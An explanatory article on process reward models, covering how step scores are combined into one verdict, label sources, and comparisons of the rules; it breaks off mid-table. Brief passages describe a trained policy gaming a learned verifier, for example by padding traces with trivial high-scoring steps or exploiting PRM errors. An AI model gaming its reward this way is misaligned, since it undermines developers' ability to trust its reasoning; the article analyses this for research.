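# Combining step-by-step verifier scores into a verdict on a whole chain of reasoning

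## Step scores and why they need to be combined

Language models solve multi-step problems by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. These steps, including the last one, which contains the answer, form a reasoning trace. A verifier is a model, program or person that judges traces. Many verifiers give each step a number, usually between 0 and 1, called a step score. Whoever uses the verifier usually has to make one decision about the whole trace, such as whether to pass its answer on to a user, so they need a combining rule, which is a function that turns the step scores into one verdict. The common rules take the lowest step score, the product of all the scores, their average, or the score of the last step. The choice of rule can determine whether a wrong answer is accepted, though it often gets only a sentence in papers.

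### An example in four steps

Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, included an arithmetic problem in the documentation for one of its verifiers. Neighbors place 18 pink plastic flamingos on Sue's lawn on Friday. On Saturday they take back a third of them, paint those white and return them. On Sunday they add another 18 pink ones. How many more pink flamingos than white ones are there at noon on Sunday? The lawn has 12 pink flamingos and 6 white ones after Saturday, and 30 pink and 6 white after Sunday. The correct answer is therefore 24, but the trace in Qwen's example arrives at 30.

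| Step | Content of the step | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On Friday there are 18 pink flamingos | 0.99 |
| 2 | A third of 18 is 6, which leaves 12 pink and 6 white; the total for Saturday is 18 pink and 6 white | 0.23 |
| 3 | On Sunday 18 + 18 = 36 pink, still 6 white | 0.68 |
| 4 | 36 − 6 = 30, so the answer is 30 | 0.94 |

The mistake is in step 2, which reaches the right count but then adds the white birds to the pink total. The verifier gave that step by far the lowest score. The next two steps do correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and the scores rise again, to 0.94 for the step that contains the wrong answer. If the pass mark is 0.5, the same verifier's scores can lead to either verdict. The trace fails if it is judged by its lowest score, but passes if it is judged by its last score or by the average, which is 0.71.

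### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a finished trace one score. To train one, developers sample many solutions from a language model, compare each final answer with the known correct one, and train the ORM to predict whether they match. Nobody has to read the reasoning to label it, but a trace that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is labeled correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a PRM as a function from a trace of *k* steps to a list of *k* numbers between 0 and 1. A PRM can show where a trace went wrong, which an ORM cannot, but its user has to combine the step scores to judge the whole trace.

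The distinction grew out of the question of whether developers should reward a model for its answers or for each step of its reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The two approaches produced similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% for a model that learned from the correctness of its answers and 22.3% for one that learned to imitate human-written solutions. Among correctly answered problems, however, annotators found at least one bad step in 12.4% when the model had learned from outcomes alone, compared with 3.8% when a PRM had guided both its training and the choice of its solutions. These reasoning-error figures are rough because the annotators disagreed a good deal.

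Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. This time the PRM did better on final answers too. When it picked one solution out of many for each problem, its choices were correct on 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. This was better than both an ORM and a majority vote among the solutions, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference from the earlier result mainly to the amount of step-level data. To compare solutions they needed one score for each, which they called "an important but straightforward detail". They multiplied the step scores and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct.

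### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from examples in which each step has a label, and how developers produce the labels affects what the scores mean.

Human annotation is the original method. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and released the result as PRM800K, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. This was expensive, and the labels were noisy. To qualify, a labeler had to agree with the researchers' own labels 75% of the time, and Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that the dataset is around 80% accurate. The annotators stopped at the first mistake in a solution. Qwen's flamingo verifier was trained on PRM800K, so its training labels did not cover steps that come after an error. That may be why its last two scores are so high, though Qwen does not discuss it. Uesato and colleagues had used a different convention, in which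 each label records whether all the steps *so far* are correct. A PRM that had learned that convention well would have given low scores to steps 2, 3 and 4, and it would then have been safe to judge the solution by its last step.

A cheaper method is to have a language model act as judge. Zeng and colleagues needed labels for subjects outside mathematics, such as law, philosophy and biology, so they prompted a large model to find the earliest bad step in each trace. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the judge on 83% of the traces it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. The prompt included the correct final answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When they removed both, agreement on the passed traces fell to 7%. Because they removed the two together, it is hard to tell how much of the judge's accuracy depended on having the answer.

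Monte Carlo estimation labels steps without a judge. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model complete a partial solution eight times from a given step and counted how many completions reached the known right answer. The step's soft label is the fraction that did, and its hard label is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise. If three of eight completions from step 2 of the flamingo trace repaired the slip and ended at 24, the faulty step would get a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. A correct step just before a difficult stretch could get a 0. The method measures how likely the completing model is to reach the right answer from that point, which can differ from whether the step is right.

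*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the three kinds of label differ. It trained PRMs on all three kinds and tested each PRM twice. In the first test, the PRM picked the best of eight solutions, and its choice counted as correct if the final answer was right. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step.

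| Source of the labels | Accuracy when picking one of eight (%) | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotation | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order of the three PRMs reverses between the two tests. In the first, the gaps are small, and a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three. In the second, the gaps are large, and the PRM trained on human labels did best, even though its dataset was the smallest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to models often reaching right answers through flawed steps. A PRM that accepts such solutions is not penalized in the first test but does badly in the second.

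Formal proof checkers have since become another source of labels. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had a model write each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary prose and once in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The checker's result on the formal step became the label for the prose step, which produced 152,000 labels without human annotators. These labels are noisy too: in an audit of 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, another model judged 13 of each 30 to be sound.

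### What people do with a verdict

Lightman and colleagues tested verdicts for selection, usually called best-of-N, in which a developer samples N traces for one question, computes a verdict for each and keeps the trace with the highest. Only the order of the verdicts matters, so halving them all would not change which trace is kept. Even for selection, there is no settled rule for combining step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Wang and colleagues, choosing among 256 solutions per problem, used the lowest step score in each. *FunPRM* (2026), on code generation, describes averaging as the typical practice, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score.

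When there is only one trace to accept or reject, its combined score has to meet a fixed threshold, so the size of the score matters, and a given score should mean the same thing from one question to the next. When Uesato and colleagues let a system hold back its doubtful answers, abstaining on 30% of the questions, its final-answer error fell from about 13% to 2.7%. Proofs are the clearest case of this accept-or-reject decision, because a proof has no short final answer to compare with a key. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train a verifier to label each step of a proof and then give an overall verdict, with one incorrect step making the whole proof incorrect. The verifier gets no reward if its verdict contradicts its own step labels.

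In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a reward. The policy, the model that writes the traces, produces many of them, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. When Wang and colleagues rewarded every step, their 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% when an ORM gave a single reward at the end. Training algorithms commonly combine these step rewards by adding up the ones that follow a decision. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this sum in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*. They credit each action only for its own step, and add this credit to the usual signal from the outcome of the whole episode.

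By 2026 step-level verification had spread well beyond school mathematics, mostly to tasks where the outcome is a poor guide to the steps that led to it. Fan and colleagues train agents on simulated, text-based household tasks of up to fifty steps. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of the 16 groups of attempts, so the outcomes gave the policy no training signal for those tasks. With step credit, final success rose from 66.3% to 90.0%. *PRO-Step* (Kim, 2026) addresses the opposite problem in question answering over retrieved documents, where a flawed search happens to produce the correct answer. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built a PRM for data-analysis agents after finding that general-purpose ones missed what they call silent errors. In one of their cases, the agent's code ran without raising an error and saved a map without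 the risk zone it was supposed to draw, but the PRM marked the step correct.

### Why a rule may not carry over

A rule that works for one of these purposes can fail at another. Suppose a verifier gives every sound step a score of 0.95. Under the product rule, a sound trace of ten steps scores 0.60, and one of forty steps scores 0.13. This does little harm in best-of-N as long as the candidates for a question are about equally long. But if the rule were used to accept or reject proofs with a threshold of 0.5, it would reject every long proof, even the sound ones.

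Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the traces change in response to the rule. If someone added four trivial steps, each scoring 0.99, to the flamingo trace, its average would rise from 0.71 to 0.85 with the error still in place. Such padding appears only by accident, if at all, among a few sampled traces, but training on the average would reinforce it wherever it appeared. Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote their solutions fixed and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their good result with the product is evidence about selection but offers little evidence about training.

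Fan and colleagues found a related problem in simulated online shopping before they had updated the policy. The agent tended to buy the wrong products, so its purchases got low step scores while its searches got high ones. Using these scores directly as rewards would have taught the agent to search more and buy less. The researchers changed the calculation so that it compared each purchase only with other purchases.

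Any choice of combining rule therefore depends on two questions. The first is what the verdict should mean. It could predict whether the final answer is right or judge whether every step is valid, and Zhang and colleagues' two tests suggest that a verifier can be good at one and poor at the other. The second is what happens when the model that writes the trace is optimized against the verdict. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a PRM is itself a learned model. Rewarding only answers that a program can check removes a learned reward model that the policy could game, and using a PRM brings one back at every step.

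## The combining rules and how they disagree on the same scores

In software, the choice of combining rule can be a single setting. The Python library scorio, which is used to choose among sampled answers, has a function that turns a trace's step scores into one number, with the options last, min, mean, prod and max. The default is last, which returns the last step's score.

This section compares the rules on three invented traces. Trace A has five steps that score 0.90 each. Trace B has five steps that score 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99. Trace C has twenty steps that score 0.95 each. In the formulas below, a trace has *k* steps with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ.

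| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (minimum) | the lowest of *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | C, A, B |
| Product | *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ | 0.590 | 0.576 | 0.358 | A, B, C |
| Sum | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ | 4.50 | 4.56 | 19.00 | C, B, A |
| Arithmetic mean | the sum divided by *k* | 0.90 | 0.912 | 0.95 | C, B, A |
| Geometric mean | the *k*-th root of the product | 0.90 | 0.896 | 0.95 | C, A, B |
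| Final step | *s*ₖ | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 | B, C, A |
| First error | *i* / *k*, where step *i* is the first to score below 0.5; 1 if there is none | 1 | 1 | 1 | all tie |

### Why the order changes

Trace C comes first under the weakest-link rule and last under the product rule. None of its steps is bad, but multiplying twenty scores of 0.95 gives only 0.358. A single extra step can change the ranking. With ten steps, trace C would have a product of 0.599 and come first, but with eleven it would have a product of 0.569 and come last. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as the probability that a step is correct if the earlier ones are. Under that interpretation, a longer trace has more chances to fail.

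The product ranks A slightly above B. One step at 0.60 lowers the product almost as much as five steps at 0.90, because 0.90⁵ is 0.59. If B's other four steps scored 1.00 instead of 0.99, its product would be 0.60 and B would rank above A.

The arithmetic mean ranks B above A. Four of B's steps each score 0.09 higher than A's, a gain of 0.36, and one scores 0.30 lower. Dividing the net gain of 0.06 by five steps gives B a lead of 0.012. The sum produces the same order as the mean, but it puts C first because C has twenty scores to add. Twenty steps at 0.30 would total 6 and also beat A and B.

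The final-step rule ranks B first because B's last step scored 0.99. The 0.60 on the step before has no effect. If B's last two steps changed places, B would drop from first to last.

In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried the first-error rule on solutions to problems with images. Their step scores run from −1 to 1 and a negative score counts as an error, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.5 on the scale used here. No step in the three traces is that low, so the rule gives all three a score of 1. With a cut-off of 0.7, B would get 4/5, or 0.80, and the others would stay at 1. The formula also wrongly gives *k*/*k*, or 1, to a trace whose only bad step is its last one, the same score as a trace with no errors. Using (*i* − 1)/*k* would fix this.

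### From the average to the minimum

The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, the power means. To compute a power mean, raise every score to some power *p*, average the results, and then undo the power:

M = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₖᵖ) / *k*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, because raising the scores to a large negative power makes the lowest one far larger than the others. At *p* = −10, for example, 0.60 becomes 165 and 0.99 becomes 1.1.

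A power mean of identical scores is always that score, so A stays at 0.90 and C at 0.95 whatever the exponent. Only B moves:

| Exponent *p* | Name | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 0.912 |
| near 0 | geometric mean | 0.896 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0.876 |
| −10 | no usual name | 0.703 |
| minus infinity | minimum | 0.60 |

B falls below A at an exponent of about 0.25. The averaging rule and the weakest-link rule therefore disagree about A and B only in how much a low score should weigh against several high ones. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) used the geometric mean, which lies between the two rules, as a milder alternative to the minimum, on the grounds that one low-scoring step makes an error more likely but does not prove the whole chain wrong. *BMX* (2022), which combined scores for individual tokens, tuned the exponent, trying values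 from −30 to 30.

Averages also depend on the scale of the scores. Many programs store logarithms of probabilities, and averaging those gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. Two developers who both average the scores, one before taking logarithms and one after, could therefore disagree on whether B is better than A. The minimum and the final step give the same ranking under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, recommends only such comparison-based rules when only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

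The product is outside the family but closely related to the geometric mean. Marichal cites Chisini's definition of a mean as the number that could replace every value without changing some chosen quantity. Keeping the sum fixed gives the arithmetic mean, and keeping the product fixed gives the geometric mean. Trace B's geometric mean is 0.896, so five steps with that score would have the same product as trace B.

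Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, connects the two rules with another adjustable parameter, α. The method adds up the logarithms of the scores and divides the sum by *k* to the power α. Setting α = 0 gives the same ranking as the product, and α = 1 gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. In the example, C is last until α reaches about 0.45 and first from about 0.48. A and B never change places because they have the same number of steps, so the division affects them equally.

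### Four properties

The combining rules disagree because they differ in four properties. The first is whether one bad step can veto the trace, that is, pull the verdict below the pass mark whatever the other steps score. The others are whether good steps can make up for a bad one, whether the number of steps changes the verdict when every step scores the same, and whether the order of the steps matters.

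| Rule | Can one bad step veto? | Can good steps make up for it? | Does length alone matter? | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Yes | No | No | No |
| Product | Yes | In a ranking, partly | Yes, longer is lower | No |
| Sum | No | Yes | Yes, longer is higher | No |
| Arithmetic mean | Only in short traces | Yes | No | No |
| Geometric mean | If its score is low enough | Yes, up to a point | No | No |
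| Final step | Only the last step can | Only the last step counts | No | Yes |
| First error | Yes, if it comes early | Only those before it help | Only after an error | Yes |

Marichal calls a rule conjunctive if its result is never higher than the lowest input. The minimum and the product are both conjunctive, so a step that scores below the pass mark always fails the trace. Under the product, higher scores on other steps can still improve a trace's rank. For example, B would rank higher if its good steps rose to 1.00, but its verdict still could not exceed 0.60.

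The geometric mean gives each step a weaker veto. A single zero makes the mean zero, and *Dynamic Ordered Weighted Averaging Functions for Complete Lattices* (2018) calls a value with this effect an absorption element. But real verifiers seldom give exact zeros, and the veto weakens as the trace gets longer. Suppose the pass mark is 0.8 and all the other steps have perfect scores of 1. One bad step fails a five-step trace if it scores below 0.33, but in a twenty-step trace it has to score below about 0.01. The arithmetic mean is more lenient. With one zero and the rest perfect scores, it is 0.80 for a five-step trace and 0.95 for a twenty-step trace.

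A weighted mean can also make order matter by degrees. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang and colleagues tested one that weights each step by its position, so the fifth step counts five times as much as the first. Trace B then gets 0.886, below A. If its weak step came first instead of fourth, it would get 0.964 and beat both A and C. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, also defaults to a mean that can give later steps more weight, but it offers the minimum for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step is disqualifying.

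Multiplying step scores works only if none are negative, since two bad steps scored −2 would multiply to +4. Some verifiers produce scores outside the range from 0 to 1. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compared several verifiers, using the product for those trained to classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those with real-valued scores, as in the papers that introduced the verifiers. Its best-of-N results therefore compare each verifier combined with its rule, so a difference between two verifiers could be partly due to the rules.

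### How often the choice matters

In best-of-N tests, changing the rule often has little effect on the share of correct answers. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as bad instead of good, the minimum was ahead, at 77.8% to 77.4%. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the results for the final step and the product differed by one percentage point on average for one solution-writing model, and by 0.1 points or less for two others. The differences between rules in *Grounding the Score* were somewhat larger. With its smallest solution-writing model, choosing one of eight solutions by the geometric mean gave 41.7% correct answers, the first-error rule 41.3% and the mean weighted towards later steps 39.5%, compared with 32.8% for a single solution.

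These figures measure only whether final answers are correct, and rules that do equally well on that measure can select different reasoning. For each question, Zheng took 32 solutions with fixed step scores from a Qwen PRM and selected one by the product of its scores and one by their geometric mean.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 |
| Correct answers, product | 447 | 372 |
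| Correct answers, geometric mean | 447 | 369 |
| Questions on which the two rules chose different solutions | 121 | 216 |
| Of these, both solutions had the right answer | 107 | 149 |

On GSM8K the two rules were equally accurate, but they selected different solutions for almost a quarter of the questions. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the final number, but it could matter a good deal to someone who wants to read the solution or train a model on it. Zheng's counts do not show which rule selected the better reasoning.

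### Ranking traces and accepting them

Best-of-N uses only the order of the verdicts, so when all the candidates have the same number of steps, the product and the geometric mean always choose the same trace, even though their values are far apart. Ties are a bigger problem. The first-error rule gives A, B and C the same verdict, so best-of-N needs another way to choose among them.

When a single trace is judged against a fixed pass mark, ties between traces don't matter, but the size of the combined score does. With a pass mark of 0.8, the weakest-link rule accepts A and C and rejects B. Both means and the final-step rule accept all three, and the product rule accepts none. Lowering the mark would not let the product rule accept C and reject B, because B has the higher product. Setting the mark at 0.8ᵏ for a trace of k steps, which gives 0.33 for five steps and about 0.01 for twenty, would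 still accept B, because a product is above 0.8ᵏ exactly when the geometric mean is above 0.8.

The weakest-link rule also rejects more sound traces as they get longer if the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose the verifier has an independent 2% chance of scoring each sound step below the pass mark. A sound trace of five steps then passes 90% of the time, and one of twenty steps only 67%. The same problem affects any rule that can reject a trace because of a single step.

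*AgentV-RL* (2026) combines two checks of a whole solution rather than scores for its steps. One check works forward through the solution and the other works backward. The method ranks candidates by the average confidence of the two checks, but it sends a solution back for revision unless both checks judge it correct.

The size of the verdicts also matters in weighted majority voting, even though it has no pass mark. This method adds up the verdicts of all traces that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Zeng and colleagues used it with the weakest-link rule. Suppose trace A gives one answer and two traces with C's scores give another. Under the product rule, A has the highest single verdict, 0.590, but the other answer wins the vote with a total of 0.717. Squaring every verdict would leave the ranking of the traces unchanged, but A's answer would then win by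 0.349 to 0.257.

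## What a step score measures decides which rule makes sense

The combining rules give different weights to the weak step in trace B, which scored 0.60. How much that step should count depends partly on what the score measures. The 0.60 could be a correctness score, meaning a 60% chance that the step itself is correct, or a value estimate, meaning a 60% chance that a model continuing from the step will reach the right final answer.

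A step's correctness score and its value can differ widely. A correct step at the start of a long calculation should get a correctness score near 1, but its value may be only 0.2 if most attempts at the calculation fail. If a step contains a slip that most models would notice and fix, its correctness score should be near 0, but its value may be 0.9. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen distinguish PRMs, which judge the current step, from value models, which predict future success. By that standard, many published PRMs are value models because they were trained on Monte Carlo labels, which count how often a step leads to the right answer.

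### The chance that every step is correct

A trace is sound if all its steps are correct, so with correctness scores the natural verdict is the probability that every step is correct. The scores alone don't determine that probability, but they limit it to a range.

The top of the range is the lowest score, because the steps can't all be correct unless the weakest one is. The bottom comes from adding up the ways to fail. Each step has an error probability of 1 minus its score, and the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of these. For a trace of *k* steps this gives

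*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ − (*k* − 1) ≤ P(all steps correct) ≤ the lowest of *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is 0. If errors in different steps are independent, the probability equals the product of the scores, which always lies within the range.

Trace B's scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99 add up to 4.56. Subtracting 4 leaves 0.56, so the chance that B is sound lies between 0.56 and 0.60. The same calculation for the other two traces gives much wider ranges.

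| Trace | Lowest possible | If errors are independent (product) | Highest possible (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: five steps at 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.590 | 0.90 |
| B: one step at 0.60, four at 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.576 | 0.60 |
| C: twenty steps at 0.95 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |

For trace B, the product and the minimum give nearly the same verdict, because one step carries nearly all the risk. For trace C, the chance that the whole trace is sound depends on how the errors are related. If the only possible error is a misreading of the question, which has a 5% chance and would spoil all twenty steps, then each step scores 0.95 and the whole trace also has a 0.95 chance of being sound. If instead no two errors could occur in the same trace, the twenty 5% risks would add up to 100%, and the trace would be certain to contain a mistake.

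The weakest-link rule uses the lowest step score as its estimate of the probability that every step is correct. This is the highest estimate the scores allow, despite the rule's reputation for strictness. Multiplying the scores gives a lower estimate, which may be too low. Steps usually build on each other, so errors tend to occur together, and the true probability is then higher than the product. The gap can become large in long traces.

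The arithmetic mean can't be this probability unless every score is the same. It estimates the share of the steps that are correct. Trace B's mean is 0.912 and its final score is 0.99, both above the upper limit of 0.60.

### Scores that take the earlier steps as correct

The product can be exact even when the errors are linked, provided that each score answers a slightly different question. The chance that two steps are both correct is the chance that the first is correct, multiplied by the chance that the second is correct *if the first is*. Extended to a whole trace, this is the chain rule of probability:

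P(all steps correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1) × … × P(step *k* correct, given all earlier steps)

For example, suppose step 1 has an 80% chance of being correct. Step 2 has a 95% chance of being correct if step 1 is correct, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that step 2 is correct is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80. A verifier that scores each step by its overall chance of being correct gives 0.80 and 0.80, whose product is 0.64. A verifier that scores step 2 on the assumption that step 1 is correct gives 0.80 and 0.95, whose product, 0.76, is the true chance that both steps are correct.

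Some ways of labeling data push a PRM towards scores of this kind. The annotators of PRM800K stopped at the first mistake. Zeng and colleagues discarded every step after the first bad one, and Zhang and colleagues discarded every step after a Monte Carlo label of 0. A PRM trains on a step from such data only if all the steps before it passed, so it learns how often a step is correct in that situation. This is a better reason to multiply its scores than the assumption that errors are independent.

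In the flamingo trace, the product is 0.99 × 0.23 × 0.68 × 0.94, or about 0.15, so it still reflects the mistake despite the high scores after it. Uesato and colleagues' labels record whether all steps *so far* are correct, so the last score already takes the place of the product. Multiplying those scores would count an early mistake again at every later step.

Conditional reward modeling is designed to produce such scores. At each step, the verifier estimates the chance that the reasoning goes wrong there, given that it has not gone wrong before. Subtracting each of these chances from 1 and multiplying the results gives the chance that the trace never goes wrong. The verifier is trained so that this product predicts whether the final answer is right. This makes the arithmetic consistent, but a trace that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still counts as a success.

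Even conditional scores usually miss evidence from later steps, because most PRMs score a step before reading the ones after it. A contradiction in step 5 may reveal that step 2 was wrong, but by then the PRM has already scored step 2. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, built a verifier called BiPRM that reads each trace forwards and backwards and combines the two scores for every step. The forward reading was better at judging late steps, and the backward reading was better at judging early ones. BiPRM picked better solutions than its forward-only counterpart in all 54 configurations tested, with an average relative gain of 10.6%.

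### The last value estimate contains the earlier ones

Correctness scores are about different events, one for each step. Value estimates are all about the same event, which is whether the final answer is right. If *V*ₜ is the value after step *t*, then

*V*ₜ = P(final answer right, given steps 1 to *t*)

Each new estimate is based on everything the previous one was, plus one more step, so the last estimate, *V*ₖ, is based on the whole trace. If it is accurate, the earlier estimates add nothing to it, and there is no reason to multiply them together, just as there is no reason to multiply Friday's forecast of Saturday's weather by Wednesday's and Thursday's.

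Suppose a trace has value estimates of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The problem is hard, so half of all attempts from any of the first three steps fail, but the last step reaches the right answer. The product is 0.125, the minimum is 0.5 and the last estimate is 1.0. Multiplying the estimates counts the same uncertainty three times, as if it were three separate risks. A rival trace with estimates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 has a product of 0.437 and a minimum of 0.6. Both the product and the minimum therefore rank the rival higher, although its answer has a 60% chance of being right and the first trace's answer is certainly right.

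There is a way to make multiplication work here. Let *V*₀ be the chance of success before any step is written, and divide each estimate by the one before it. The product of these ratios is

(*V*₁ / *V*₀) × (*V*₂ / *V*₁) × … × (*V*ₖ / *V*ₖ₋₁) = *V*ₖ / *V*₀

The intermediate estimates cancel. *V*₀ is the same for every candidate solution to a question, so ranking the solutions by this product gives the same order as ranking them by the last estimate.

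*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a related division to bring Monte Carlo labels closer to correctness. It divides the success rate after a step by the rate at which the same model solves the question from scratch, and caps the result at 1. If a model solves a question 40% of the time from scratch and still does so 40% of the time after step 1, that step gets a label of 1 instead of 0.4, because it didn't lower the success rate.

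Ding and colleagues arrived at this correction by comparing Monte Carlo labels from four models with human annotations of 3,400 solutions. On questions a model rarely solved, the labels tended to put the first error too early, because the model failed even after a correct start. Labels from strong models often put it too late on questions that were easy for them, because the models recovered from the mistake. Division helps with the first problem. For the second, Ding and colleagues don't automatically give full marks to the two steps before the apparent error. Their method of cleaning the data and training on it raised a PRM's score for finding the first error from 19.9 to 59.1.

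Hard labels have a similar effect, though they are cruder. A step whose true value is 0.5 gets a hard label of 1 if at least one of eight completions succeeds, which happens 99.6% of the time. Even a step with a value of 0.1 gets a 1 57% of the time. A PRM that learns from hard labels therefore comes close to estimating whether the trace can still be rescued. If it learned this perfectly, the estimates of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 would become 0.996, 0.996, 0.996 and 1.0. Their product would be 0.99, so multiplying such scores lowers the result very little.

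The case for using only the last estimate also assumes that it is accurate. A verifier may be less reliable at checking a final answer than at detecting doubtful reasoning halfway through. If its errors at different steps are partly independent, the earlier scores can help correct the last one. The derivation is a reason to expect the final-step rule to do well with Monte Carlo labels, but only experiments can show whether it does.

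### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

Lightman and colleagues made the first comparison in 2023, using human labels and 1,860 solutions per problem from a model based on GPT-4. The product and the minimum did almost equally well. This result can't settle which rule makes sense, because both rules are reasonable for correctness scores and the paper did not report the final-step rule.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared the minimum, the product and the last score on competition problems from the MATH dataset, using solutions by Google's PaLM 2. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but found that its mistakes were easy to exploit with best-of-N, probably because a different model had written the solutions in PRM800K. They switched to soft Monte Carlo labels with 16 completions per step.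 With these, the last score did better than the other two, and they suggested the soft labels were the reason.

When only its final score counts, a PRM does the same job as an ORM. It still outperformed an ORM trained on the same base model. Snell and colleagues suspected that learning to score every step had made the verifier better at evaluating solutions, even though they used only the last score to select an answer.

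*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a direct test because it varied the labels as well as the rule. It compared seven rules, again on MATH problems, using solutions by two Llemma models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. The final-step rule did not do very well with a PRM trained on human labels, but it worked much better with one trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels.

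Their most informative result came from a third verifier, trained on both human step labels and labels for whether the final answer was right. The final-step rule worked much better with this verifier too. Its human step labels came from the same dataset as the first verifier's, so the main difference was that its last score had been trained to predict whether the final answer was right.

Even so, Sun and colleagues found that the minimum worked well in best-of-N and the product worked well in weighted majority voting, so they used those rules instead of the final-step rule in their main experiments. One of their examples shows how weighting can change the outcome of a vote. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer, and the question asks for the length of a hallway it crosses in 90 seconds. Among the sampled solutions, 139 gave the wrong answer, 36 meters, and 99 gave the right one,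 10 meters. After the verifier weighted the solutions, the right answer had a total of 23.7 and the wrong one had 11.3.

### The Qwen study

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues based recommendations on this explanation. They argued that multiplying correctness scores or taking the lowest is generally acceptable, but that estimates from Monte Carlo labels depend on each other, so the last estimate should be used as the score for the whole solution. Their study is also the largest comparison of the rules, covering eleven PRMs and two policies.

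Human reviewers checked a random sample of right-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to find out how often right answers rest on flawed steps. A substantial share contained errors, and the share rose with problem difficulty. In best-of-N, a verifier gets no credit for correctly marking down such a solution, and it loses a point if the solution it prefers has a wrong answer.

Most of the PRMs seldom ran that risk, because they missed the errors. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, found the faulty step in 13.9% of them, averaged over four sets of problems. A PRM that Qwen trained on human labels found it in 38.2%, and the two PRMs that Qwen released found it in 53.9% and 58.1%. These averages are rough, since one of the four sets has only seven solutions.

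Four of the PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these PRMs had drifted from judging steps to judging answers. But the pattern could also be normal for value estimates. An accurate value estimate falls to 0 once a wrong answer is certain, so every wrong solution would have its lowest score at the end. Either way, the weakest-link and final-step rules give such a response the same verdict, which limits how well any experiment can distinguish them.

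To train the PRMs it released, the Qwen team produced Monte Carlo labels, asked a language model to judge the same steps, and kept only the solutions where the two agreed on the location of the error. In a trial, this left about 40% of the data. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, and raising the number of successful completions needed for a positive label made the results worse. Both findings suggest that labels should record whether a step is acceptable rather than how promising it is.

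The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each rule picked one of eight solutions, averaged over seven English-language tests. It includes the seven PRMs whose label type is clear.

| PRM | Labels | 7B policy: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B policy: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
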